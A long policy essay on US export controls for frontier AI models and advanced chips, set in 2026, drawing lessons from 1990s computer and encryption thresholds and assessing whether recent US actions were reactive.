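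Partners need a service that can run separately from the public one. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute, although the order did not restrict American agencies. If a developer gives vetted partners separate servers and accounts, it can turn off the public version of a model and keep the defenders' version running. Setting this up generally takes weeks for a company that already sells to government customers, provided it does the work before an emergency.

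Foreign employees are easier to identify than foreign customers. Employers must verify that every new worker may work in the United States, and when they sponsor an engineer for an H-1B visa, they must state whether sharing technology with that person requires an export license. A company could therefore list the affected employees within days. It is even faster to exempt all of them, as Commerce eventually did for Anthropic.

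Over the longer term, an employee's access should depend on their job. An engineer who improves the chat interface doesn't need to copy model weights, whatever their nationality. A company can record every access, require two people to approve any copy, and give sensitive duties only to staff who have passed further vetting. US law restricts hiring discrimination based on citizenship, so the company should keep these checks separate from recruitment.

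### Securing the weights

A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry one terabyte of model weights out of a data center in about 13 minutes. To prevent this, a company has to control every route out of the servers that hold the weights. It can encrypt the weights in storage, decrypt them only on approved machines, and keep those machines off the general company network.

The hardest part of limiting outbound data is that the model still has to answer users. Around 300 people each receiving 50 tokens a second would be enough to reach the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule's limit on how fast data can leave a system holding a one-terabyte model. A busy service therefore needs a gateway that passes only text and checks that the amount leaving matches the number of tokens the model produced. Even then, a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, though this would be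 slow and require control of the software behind the gateway.

A company can tighten permissions and add logs in a few months. Isolating hardware and vetting administrators take longer, and a new secure building may take more than a year, so officials should not impose all of this as a condition a few days before a launch. They could start while the model is still in training, since thieves can also take unfinished weights, and require the basic measures at once and set dates for the rest.

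## Keeping the rules up to date

A threshold on a fast-moving technology can become outdated in two ways. Ordinary products improve until they cross it, so companies need licenses to sell things that anyone can already buy. Engineers also achieve the same capability through new methods that the threshold does not measure. US officials ran into both problems in the 1990s, when they controlled computer exports by speed.

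### Speed limits for exported computers

The government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, traces the changes (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The table shows the speed above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a license. The first two figures also applied to other countries.

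| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold, and five of the seven increases came within two and a half years. Officials had little choice about raising it. In *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998), the Commerce official then in charge of export controls told senators that the average desktop was already faster than the machines the government had treated as supercomputers five years earlier. By 2004 new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license under the 1996 threshold.

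The threshold also applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could get around it by linking many slower machines into a cluster. Commerce's technical advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Fifteen months later the president set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS. In December 2000 GAO called the system ineffective, and its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, one of the countries the threshold was meant to restrict.

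Scientists and officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. Scientists at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine, while the State Department thought clusters had made the fastest computers impossible to control. A threshold on training computation has a similar gap, since users can run many copies of a smaller model.

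GAO mainly objected to how officials chose the numbers. Congress had required the president to justify each increase by examining foreign availability, every potential military use, and the effect on national security. The report on the August 2000 increase covered 22 of 172 known military uses. For the January 2002 increase, officials relied on an industry forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO checked with the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials said they had not done a foreign availability study because industry had made its case informally.

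The next threshold, in 2006, was no better documented. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of why officials had preferred it to the alternatives. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of them could go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a license or conditions.

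This is good evidence that officials reasoned carelessly, but not that the increases harmed national security. Nobody knows whether they did, because the government could not monitor how buyers used many of the computers. Reinsch argued that speed hardly mattered, because engineers had designed the weapons in the American arsenal on computers slower than 1,000 MTOPS, and skill, experience and test data counted for more. He was defending his department's policy, but his example is strong. His argument is less reassuring about AI models, which might supply some of the skill that a fast computer could not.

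### When the measure itself wears out

By 2006 raising the threshold was no longer enough, because MTOPS gave ordinary computers credit for simple operations of little use in scientific work and overstated their scientific performance by as much as a factor of two. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. The formula multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector machines, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other machines.

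The new threshold of 0.75 meant that a vector supercomputer needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary machine above 2.5 trillion. The different weights let officials keep control of the specialized machines that worried them most while freeing common ones. The change took more than five years. GAO recommended a panel of experts in December 2000, Commerce convened it in 2004, and the new formula took effect in April 2006.

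While making the change, BIS found numbers it had forgotten. One provision still exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a rule about notifying Congress, although no controlled computer was that slow anymore. BIS admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure while raising the main threshold. Another limit, for antiterrorism controls, stood at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s personal computer chip. BIS converted that limit to the new unit without raising it. This may have been deliberate, since the government wanted to keep almost any computer from the countries concerned.

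AI rules could also end up with forgotten figures, because the same threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in California's 2024 bill, the AI Diffusion Rule and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. If officials define a threshold once and have every other provision refer to that definition, they only have to correct it in one place.

BIS still controls computers by weighted teraflops. According to BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the Arrangement's members agreed in December 2021 to raise the threshold from 29 to 70, which they expected to allow for "a few years' growth". The change took effect in the United States fifteen months later, in March 2023. That pace may be tolerable for large computers but is too slow for AI models.

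### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its strength depends partly on the length of the key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The US government originally controlled most encryption products as munitions. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* describes a 1992 agreement under which the State Department would permit exports of mass-market software that used either of two encryption methods with keys of about 40 bits.

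Critics immediately said that 40 bits was too weak. There are about 1.1 trillion keys of that length, so a computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in under 13 days, and a thousand such computers could do it in 18 minutes. The limit also became weaker every year as computers got faster. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, each doubling lets an attacker search keys one bit longer in the same time, so by 2000 a 40-bit key gave about as much protection as a 35-bit key had in 1992.

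The government loosened its encryption controls in stages. In December 1996 it moved nonmilitary encryption to Commerce's list, through *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002). It also eased controls on products for banks and on those with key recovery, which allows the key to be retrieved without the user. In 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, which have 65,536 times as many possible keys as 40-bit products, and on stronger products for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

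In January 2000 officials largely stopped relying on key length, a threshold that kept going out of date, and looked instead at the product and the buyer. Under the policy described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000), a company could export encryption of any strength to nongovernment users in most countries after a technical review.

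A U.S. Senate bill proposed a more automatic solution. It would have let companies export strong encryption as soon as equally strong foreign products were generally available. The threshold would have risen with foreign technology, without anyone having to choose a new number.

Encryption is a close precedent for open-weight models, since anyone could copy the software and foreign programmers could write their own from published mathematics. It is a weaker precedent for the best closed models, which require enormous numbers of chips to train. Obsolescence also may not have ended the encryption controls by itself, because companies wanted foreign sales and the government was also fighting the free-speech lawsuits.

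### The process for emerging technologies

ECRA's process for identifying emerging technologies was supposed to find the important ones before they became a problem. Commerce began asking for public comments in November 2018. According to GAO's 2025 audit, an Emerging Technology Steering Committee leads the work, and BIS had sent Congress ten reports by then. BIS told the auditors that agencies had to cooperate to evaluate technologies such as quantum computing and AI.

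In August 2022, nearly four years after the first request for comments, BIS added four technologies that met the criteria. The Wassenaar members had already agreed to control all four the previous December. BIS did not create an entry for AI model weights until January 2025, and it never enforced it.

Four is not the total for the whole period, and GAO's account of the process does not include a count. A short list could also reflect good judgment, since officials may examine a technology and decide that controlling it would do more harm than good. But the process had not produced a published description of dangerous cyber models that Commerce could point to in June 2026. This record gives reason to doubt that a general duty to look for new technologies will produce timely rules without deadlines for particular decisions.

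### A fixed threshold and a moving one

A small example shows how quickly a fixed threshold for AI models could go out of date. Suppose 20 companies each release one model a year. In the first year, the largest model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and each of the others takes about 30% less than the one ranked just above it, so two models exceed 10^26 operations. Suppose also that every company's training computation quadruples each year, the low end of the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch AI estimated for frontier models in 2024.

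An indexed threshold changes automatically with another quantity. Here it starts at 10^26 and rises at the same rate as the training computation of the best open-weight model. The last two columns show what happens if that computation grows as fast as other models' or only doubles each year.

| | Largest model (operations) | New models above fixed threshold | Above indexed threshold, open-weight model keeps pace | Above indexed threshold, open-weight model doubles |
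|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 1 year | 6 × 10^26 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After 2 years | 2.4 × 10^27 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| After 3 years | 9.6 × 10^27 | 14 | 2 | 8 |

After three years the fixed threshold covers 14 of the 20 companies, including one whose model used about a ninetieth of the leader's computation. With fivefold growth it would cover 16. It would cover eight if all the companies only doubled their computation each year, which is about how fast officials raised the computer threshold between 1992 and 2002.

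The indexed threshold avoids much of this, but it makes the opposite error worse. An efficient developer might nearly match the leader with a tenth of the computation, as Moonshot roughly did with Kimi K2.5. Its model would be below the fixed threshold at first but above it by the second year, at 2.4 × 10^26. If the indexed threshold kept pace with the leaders, the developer would stay below it indefinitely. This is another reason to compare test results instead of training computation.

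BIS could, for example, require a license for any model that solves at least five more tasks on an exploit test than the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 on the British and American test of Chrome exploits, so the threshold would be five if it were still the best open-weight model. If someone released an open-weight model that solved 12, the threshold would rise to 17, and a closed model that solved 15 would no longer need a license.

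Under this rule, a company could publish one of its own models to free another from controls, so BIS should not count models from the applicant or its affiliates. Testers would also need to have a harder test ready before an open-weight model solves 37 of the 41 tasks, because no model could then score five higher.

The rule would also need to define availability. In February 2000, GAO could not assess the 1999 computer thresholds because officials had justified them with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which neither the law nor the regulations defined. For AI models, BIS could count a model as available once the public has been able to download its weights for thirty days.

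### Making sure that someone looks

An index can only follow changes in what it measures, so people still have to notice when the test is wrong or a new technique gets around it. Scheduled reviews are the obvious way to make them check. President Clinton decided in 1993 to have computer controls assessed periodically, which led to substantial studies in 1995 and 1998.

Rules reviewed on a regular schedule can still go out of date if reviewers skip entries. The Wassenaar members have revised their lists every year since 1996. Yet one entry, covering technical data on four industrial processes, stayed the same until they agreed to remove it in 2021. By then, manufacturers were using the processes for ordinary products such as golf clubs and cars.

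Reviewers should therefore have to answer specific questions about each entry. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer reasoned that a computer control works only if important security problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the skill to use them for such problems, and the computers have features that make control practical. Reviewers could adapt these conditions to an AI model by asking what dangerous task it makes possible, who could use it for that task, and whether a license requirement would keep the model from them. If any answer does not support the control, it should be ended or changed.

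A review every three months would be reasonable for models. The June 2026 order, as quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, already directs agencies to "develop and maintain" their cyber benchmark, so quarterly reviews would fit within that duty.

Some developments shouldn't wait three months. Officials could list events that require a review within two weeks, such as an open-weight model matching a controlled one, the theft of controlled weights, or a new technique that lets a model below the threshold pass the exploit test. The report of a 70,000-MTOPS cluster in 1999 should have set off a review. No list will cover everything, so BIS should also let outsiders request a review by submitting evidence that its testers can reproduce.

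Technical advisers can help spot such events, but officials have to use their advice. Commerce's committee was right about clusters, but the thresholds set in 2000 still did not account for them. BIS could be required to publish a reply to each formal warning within thirty days. The committee would also need members with no commercial interest in the controls. The mistaken forecast about Itanium servers came from companies that wanted a higher threshold, and AI developers would have similar reasons to exaggerate what foreign competitors can do.

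Automatic expiry is the strongest protection against neglect. A threshold might lapse after a year unless BIS published new test results to support it. Such a rule would have removed the forgotten 500-MTOPS figure. But a busy agency might miss the date for a control that is still needed. A brief lapse in controls on hosted access would do limited harm, but weights released during a lapse could not be recalled. A control on weights should therefore continue for a short, fixed period past its expiry date while BIS explains the delay to Congress.

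### Predictability for companies and flexibility for officials

Companies need to know the rules when they plan a launch, while officials want to respond to things nobody foresaw. A fixed threshold is easy to plan around until officials change it. If the threshold is indexed, a company knows the formula but cannot be sure what the figure will be in six months. BIS could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the current figure every quarter and guaranteeing that the figure in force when a developer submits a model for testing will apply to that model for 90 days.

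The timing of a change also matters, as the computer controls show. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling certain computers below the license threshold, and Congress made the president wait 180 days after reporting an increase in the notification level before it could take effect. Clinton reported an increase to 28,000 MTOPS on August 30, 2000. According to the Federal Register (2000), it would take effect on February 26, 2001. By then he had raised the license threshold to 85,000 MTOPS. The waiting period is now 60 days.

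A delay before loosening a control makes sense for weights but does little good for hosted access, where the decision is easy to reverse. Tighter controls on weights should take effect at once, but customers who depend on a hosted model need notice before they lose it, except in an emergency.

Acting quickly can also strain relations with allies. When the United States raised its supercomputer threshold to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 without Japan's agreement, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States again raised its computer threshold before the other Wassenaar members had agreed, and State Department officials told GAO that this could make future agreements harder. The members adopted the same figure that December, but BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) shows that the United States took another year to put the decision into its own rules.

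For AI models, allies could agree on a formula and a shared test instead of a fixed threshold. The threshold would then change in every participating country when a better open-weight model appeared, and the governments would need to renegotiate only when the test stopped working.

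## Judging whether policy only reacts to new models

A government that often changes its rules may still be following a plan. Representative Jayapal's complaint about ad hoc enforcement concerned a single order, which is weak evidence about a whole policy. Testing the wider charge that the United States only reacts to new models requires first saying what evidence would count against it.

### A definition that evidence could contradict

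Four signs would point to a reactive decision:

- Officials act within 30 days of a launch or news event, and the action clearly concerns that event.
- The affected company has no public standard to check its product against, either beforehand or in the action itself.
- Officials leave a similar product alone.
- Officials undo the action within six months without new evidence about the danger.

A decision that shows three of these signs is reactive, and a policy is reactive if most of its decisions are. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary.

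To count as a reaction to a model launch, a policy action has to concern that launch, because launches are so frequent. If companies launched notable models at random, once every two weeks on average, 88% of all days would fall within 30 days after a launch, so almost any decision would seem to follow one. Even a gap of three days or less would occur by chance 19% of the time.

The condition about new evidence keeps sensible reversals out of the count, such as when officials lift a control after a company repairs a flaw.

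### US actions since 2022

| Date | Action | What came before | Trigger to action | Action to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Broad chip controls on China | Letters to Nvidia and AMD, public by September 1 | 36 days after the letters | Partly eased after 3 years |
| October 17, 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese chip | 6 to 7 weeks | Partly eased after 2 years |
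| January 15, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Change of president due in 5 days | No single trigger | 118 days |
| April 9, 2025 | Letter restricting Nvidia's H20 chip | DeepSeek's R1, January 20 | 79 days | 96 days |
| September 30, 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Worries about diversion through subsidiaries | No single trigger | Under 2 months |
| January 2026 | Easier licensing of some advanced chips for China | Lobbying by Nvidia | No single trigger | None known |
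| Late February 2026 | Draft worldwide chip rule | Promise in May 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule | About 9 months | About 2 weeks |
| May 31, 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' sites abroad | Uncertainty since May 13, 2025 | 383 days | None known |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on frontier models | Mythos Preview, April | 1 to 2 months | None known |
| June 12, 2026 | Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5's launch, June 9 | 3 days | 18 days |
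| June 25, 2026 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Its planned launch | Before the launch | 13 days |
| November 16, 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, November 12 | 4 days | None known |

The October 2022 rules are the clearest case of planning. They came 54 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and an analyst at Forecast International noted at the time how little media attention they received. Commerce had begun with private letters to Nvidia and AMD, which caused confusion when they became public. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the October rules gave the complete picture. Commerce thus turned private letters into a public rule within weeks, which it never did with the June 2026 letter.

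The revision a year later was partly meant to fix flaws in the first rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that BIS had relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. BIS had also underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips. Huawei's phone showed that Chinese factories could make more advanced chips than the controls were meant to allow. But the phone probably did not prompt the revision, because BIS had asked for comments on the first rules a year earlier, according to its *Export controls on semiconductor manufacturing items* (2023).

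### DeepSeek's R1 and the reversals on chips

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step, on the day President Trump took office. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost much less to use. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. The Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices.

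None of these measures was an export control. BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before R1 appeared, but the rule exempted open-weight models.

The closest thing to an export-control response to R1 came on April 9, when the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits. Some members of Congress had urged restrictions on the chip after R1 appeared, but the government's stated reason was that it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. R1 may have hastened the decision, but the different stated reason and the 79-day gap after R1's launch make this a weak example of policy reacting to a new model.

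The reversal is better evidence of instability. On July 14, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses for the H20. Lutnick connected the change to trade talks over rare-earth magnets. Neither the chip nor its usefulness in a supercomputer had changed.

Trade talks also led BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. In January 2026, the law firm adds, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to judge each application separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that selling the H200 to China creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder.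 Some of that ambiguity remained in November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should get nothing above the H100. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, so it is unclear whether Bessent counted it as above the H100.

The administration also had trouble replacing the Diffusion Rule. When it abandoned the rule in May 2025, Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the form and timing of the promised replacement were still unknown. A draft went to other agencies in late February 2026, and Commerce withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, called this the administration's "latest backpedaling". An official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)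 said the discussions had only been preliminary. That is a fair defense, because agencies circulate drafts to find out whether they are sound.

On Sunday, May 31, Commerce issued guidance that Chinese companies' sites outside China needed licenses for advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) says this closes a possible loophole, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributes the loophole to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier read the guidance as a reminder that older requirements still applied. Either way, exporters spent a year without a clear answer, and it is unknown how many chips they shipped in that time.

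### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the Nvidia chips they could not buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. On November 16, BIS filed an interim final rule to restrict such rentals. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

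Under the rule, a company needs a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

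An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their full 16-bit speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one rented site. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts several data centers as one if they share work over a network. But a customer might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would work poorly for training one large model but well for running many copies of a finished one.

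The control also applies after chips are sold. If a Malaysian data center later begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit, its owner needs a license, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, to continue serving them. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

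To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports. Chip factories now have fewer ways to show that a foreign designer's product is not a controlled AI chip. The rule's data center restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, wherever the data center is, though *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as restricting data centers in embargoed countries.

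The rule does not restrict access to American AI models. It also does not treat renting a chip as an export, since the license requirement applies to supplying the chip or changing its use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its old position on cloud computing.

The rule followed a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On October 29, the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found he had a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. Trump announced an FBI investigation on November 8, and Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after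 his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that China denied trying to ensnare him and that Nvidia saw no reason to believe anyone had compromised its secrets. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the company has said there is no evidence of this.

The scandal probably hastened a rule that was already on the way. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal, which may be right about the timing, but the idea was much older. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* had already described how the Chinese company iFlyTek rented restricted chips. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) dates the first news of a draft to late August, about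 eleven weeks before the rule came out. BIS had also planned to rescind the Diffusion Rule formally by the end of September. Officials are unlikely to have written the new rule's 132 pages in the 18 days after the first report about Huang.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. According to the August report, Commerce was working on the draft. Both accounts could be true if the White House and the Treasury took over an existing text. The wording suggests that Commerce did not want to be responsible for the result.

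### Applying the test

| Action | Clear trigger within 30 days | No public standard | Similar product left alone | Undone within 6 months without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 chip rules | No | No | No | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No | No | No | Yes |
| H20 letter | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| June executive order | No | Partly, since the threshold is secret | No | No |
| June letter to Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
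| Request to OpenAI | Partly, since it came before the launch | Yes | None known | No |
| November chip rule | Yes | No | No | Too early to say |

Only the June letter comes close to showing three signs, and whether it does depends on what counts as a similar product. Commerce did nothing about other models that could find the same vulnerabilities, but officials said those models fell short of Mythos. OpenAI got a request instead of an order for GPT-5.6, which was comparable, but nobody had reported a flaw in that model and the public could not yet use it. The letter's withdrawal doesn't count as a reactive reversal because it followed a tested fix.

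The claim that US policy only reacts to new models is too strong, because most of the general rules were not responses to a launch. The record does support two narrower criticisms, that officials made decisions about individual models without a public standard and that they reversed chip controls for reasons unrelated to the danger.

The June executive order strengthens the first criticism. It preceded the letter, so the administration already knew that it needed a threshold for dangerous cyber models. Agencies had 60 days to develop one, and Commerce acted on day 10. Forecast International's analyst thought the benchmark was almost certainly unfinished and the letter somewhat inconsistent with the administration's stated method. He also cited a Politico report that Bessent and the national cyber director told Anthropic the NSA had verified the jailbreak. If so, officials had checked at least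 some of the technical facts. But confirming that a jailbreak works does not show how much danger it adds, and Anthropic could not have looked that up.

### Other explanations for the same record

Officials may prefer flexible rules. When BIS revised the chip controls in 2023, an expert at CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, called a "moving target" necessary for a fast-changing technology. A preference for flexibility explains the Biden-era record well. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* finds that the December 2024 rules changed details but still served the purposes of the 2022 ones. That preference explains the later reversals less well, because the aim seemed to shift between denying China advanced chips and using them as a bargaining chip. Miller & Chevalier observe that officials increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool.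 Using controls to bargain can be a deliberate strategy, but it leaves companies as uncertain about future rules as they would be if there were no strategy.

Conflict with Anthropic is another possible explanation, since the Pentagon was already fighting the company in court and no other AI developer is known to have received such a letter. But less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the government, to hold back a model too. Commerce also dropped the controls while the Pentagon dispute continued. Hostility may have made officials less patient on June 12, but it cannot explain the chip reversals.

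Other evidence also points to divided agencies. On November 13, Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, call this an unusually public rebuke. Two days earlier, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cited sources who said Trump approved action three times while Lutnick stalled. The administration disputes that account, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026). But ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick may have waited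 to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The departments and former staff also describe enforcement differently. Commerce and Justice said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and made on-site checks in June 2025, and that Justice then took the lead. CBS News reported that dozens of chip investigations nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began sending cases to the FBI. A former official quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Both accounts could be true, since the Megaspeed investigation could have continued while others stalled.

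Division among agencies can itself produce reactive policy, so the two explanations are compatible. If agencies are deadlocked, a scandal or an alarming phone call may let one side prevail, and the government then acts within days on a problem it has known about for years. This fits the November rule very well. It fits the June letter less certainly, though according to one report, the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable launched.

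These problems seem to have been foreseeable. BIS put rented computing power outside its rules in 2009, and in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". Officials could have predicted that somebody would find a jailbreak, though not the exact one Amazon found, since Anthropic expected one too. They also had about two months after Mythos Preview to decide what to do.

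### What a dozen cases can show

Twelve actions are enough to disprove a claim about all of US policy, since that takes only one or two clear exceptions, but too few to measure how often officials react. Only three of the twelve concern access to particular models or the choice of models to review, and all three happened within 24 days under the same officials. If each decision independently had a 50% chance of being reactive, two decisions in a row would both be reactive a quarter of the time.

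The table also leaves out the many models that companies launched between 2022 and 2026 without any known government response. It could therefore look the same whether officials responded to every launch or to one in fifty. A fair count would start with a list of launches that passed some fixed level of ability, then record what officials did about each.

The dates alone also cannot show officials' motives, because a secret plan looks the same from outside as no plan. Emails, drafts and test results from before June 12 would be better evidence than any number of additional dates.

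### Observations that would decide the question

A dangerous model that attracts little attention would be the most useful case for judging the reactive explanation. If officials restricted the model because of a test result, before any newspaper or rival company raised the alarm, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. Ignoring the model until a scandal broke would support it.

Another good test is whether officials treat two companies alike when their models score similarly on the same cyber benchmark. Equal treatment would suggest that officials are applying a standard. If one company gets an order and the other gets a request, officials should be able to say how the risks differ. Outsiders can check this only if the government publishes the scores, or at least the criteria.

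The November rule will provide evidence sooner. BIS could amend it after the comment period and explain why, which would look like ordinary rulemaking. If BIS instead suspends it during trade talks with China, without new evidence about the risk, the rule will follow the same pattern as the H20 letter and the Affiliates Rule.

For models, it would help to count how many of the next five restrictions rest on a criterion that the government published at least a month beforehand. If at least four do, June 2026 will look like the improvised start of a more orderly policy. If at least four do not, and companies again learn the standard from the order itself or not at all, the critics' case will be much stronger than it is now.

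## Staffing and organizing the agencies

To treat similar models alike, the government needs staff who can test them, write rules about them and decide license applications before the next models arrive. These staff are spread across several agencies. BIS handles the export rules and licenses, CAISI and the NSA test models, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications.

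Within BIS, Export Administration drafts rules and handles licenses, and Export Enforcement looks for violations. A third office, created in 2022, keeps risky foreign technology out of American supply chains and has little to do with exports.

### How the agencies review an application

Suppose a developer needs a license to send a model's weights to a data center in India. Under the EAR, BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to the other departments. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency group called the Operating Committee and, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A department that still objects can appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president.

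The EAR allow 14 days for the Operating Committee stage, 11 for the advisory committee and 11 for the board, with five days to appeal after each. These periods and the first 39 days add up to 90 days, the legal limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. The clock stops only in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

A ninety-day review is tolerable for a machine tool but long for an AI model. In December, Raschka measured almost exactly that lag between the best proprietary models and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. A fully disputed application could therefore end just as a comparable model becomes available for anyone to download.

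The June letter went through none of these steps, but the review would matter a great deal under a lasting control on weights. In its 2025 audit, GAO found that the reviewing departments often lacked information they needed. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the departments through a classified one. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified site that few reviewers outside BIS can open. Energy Department officials said they did not always know that such a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, in which BIS shares more of its information.

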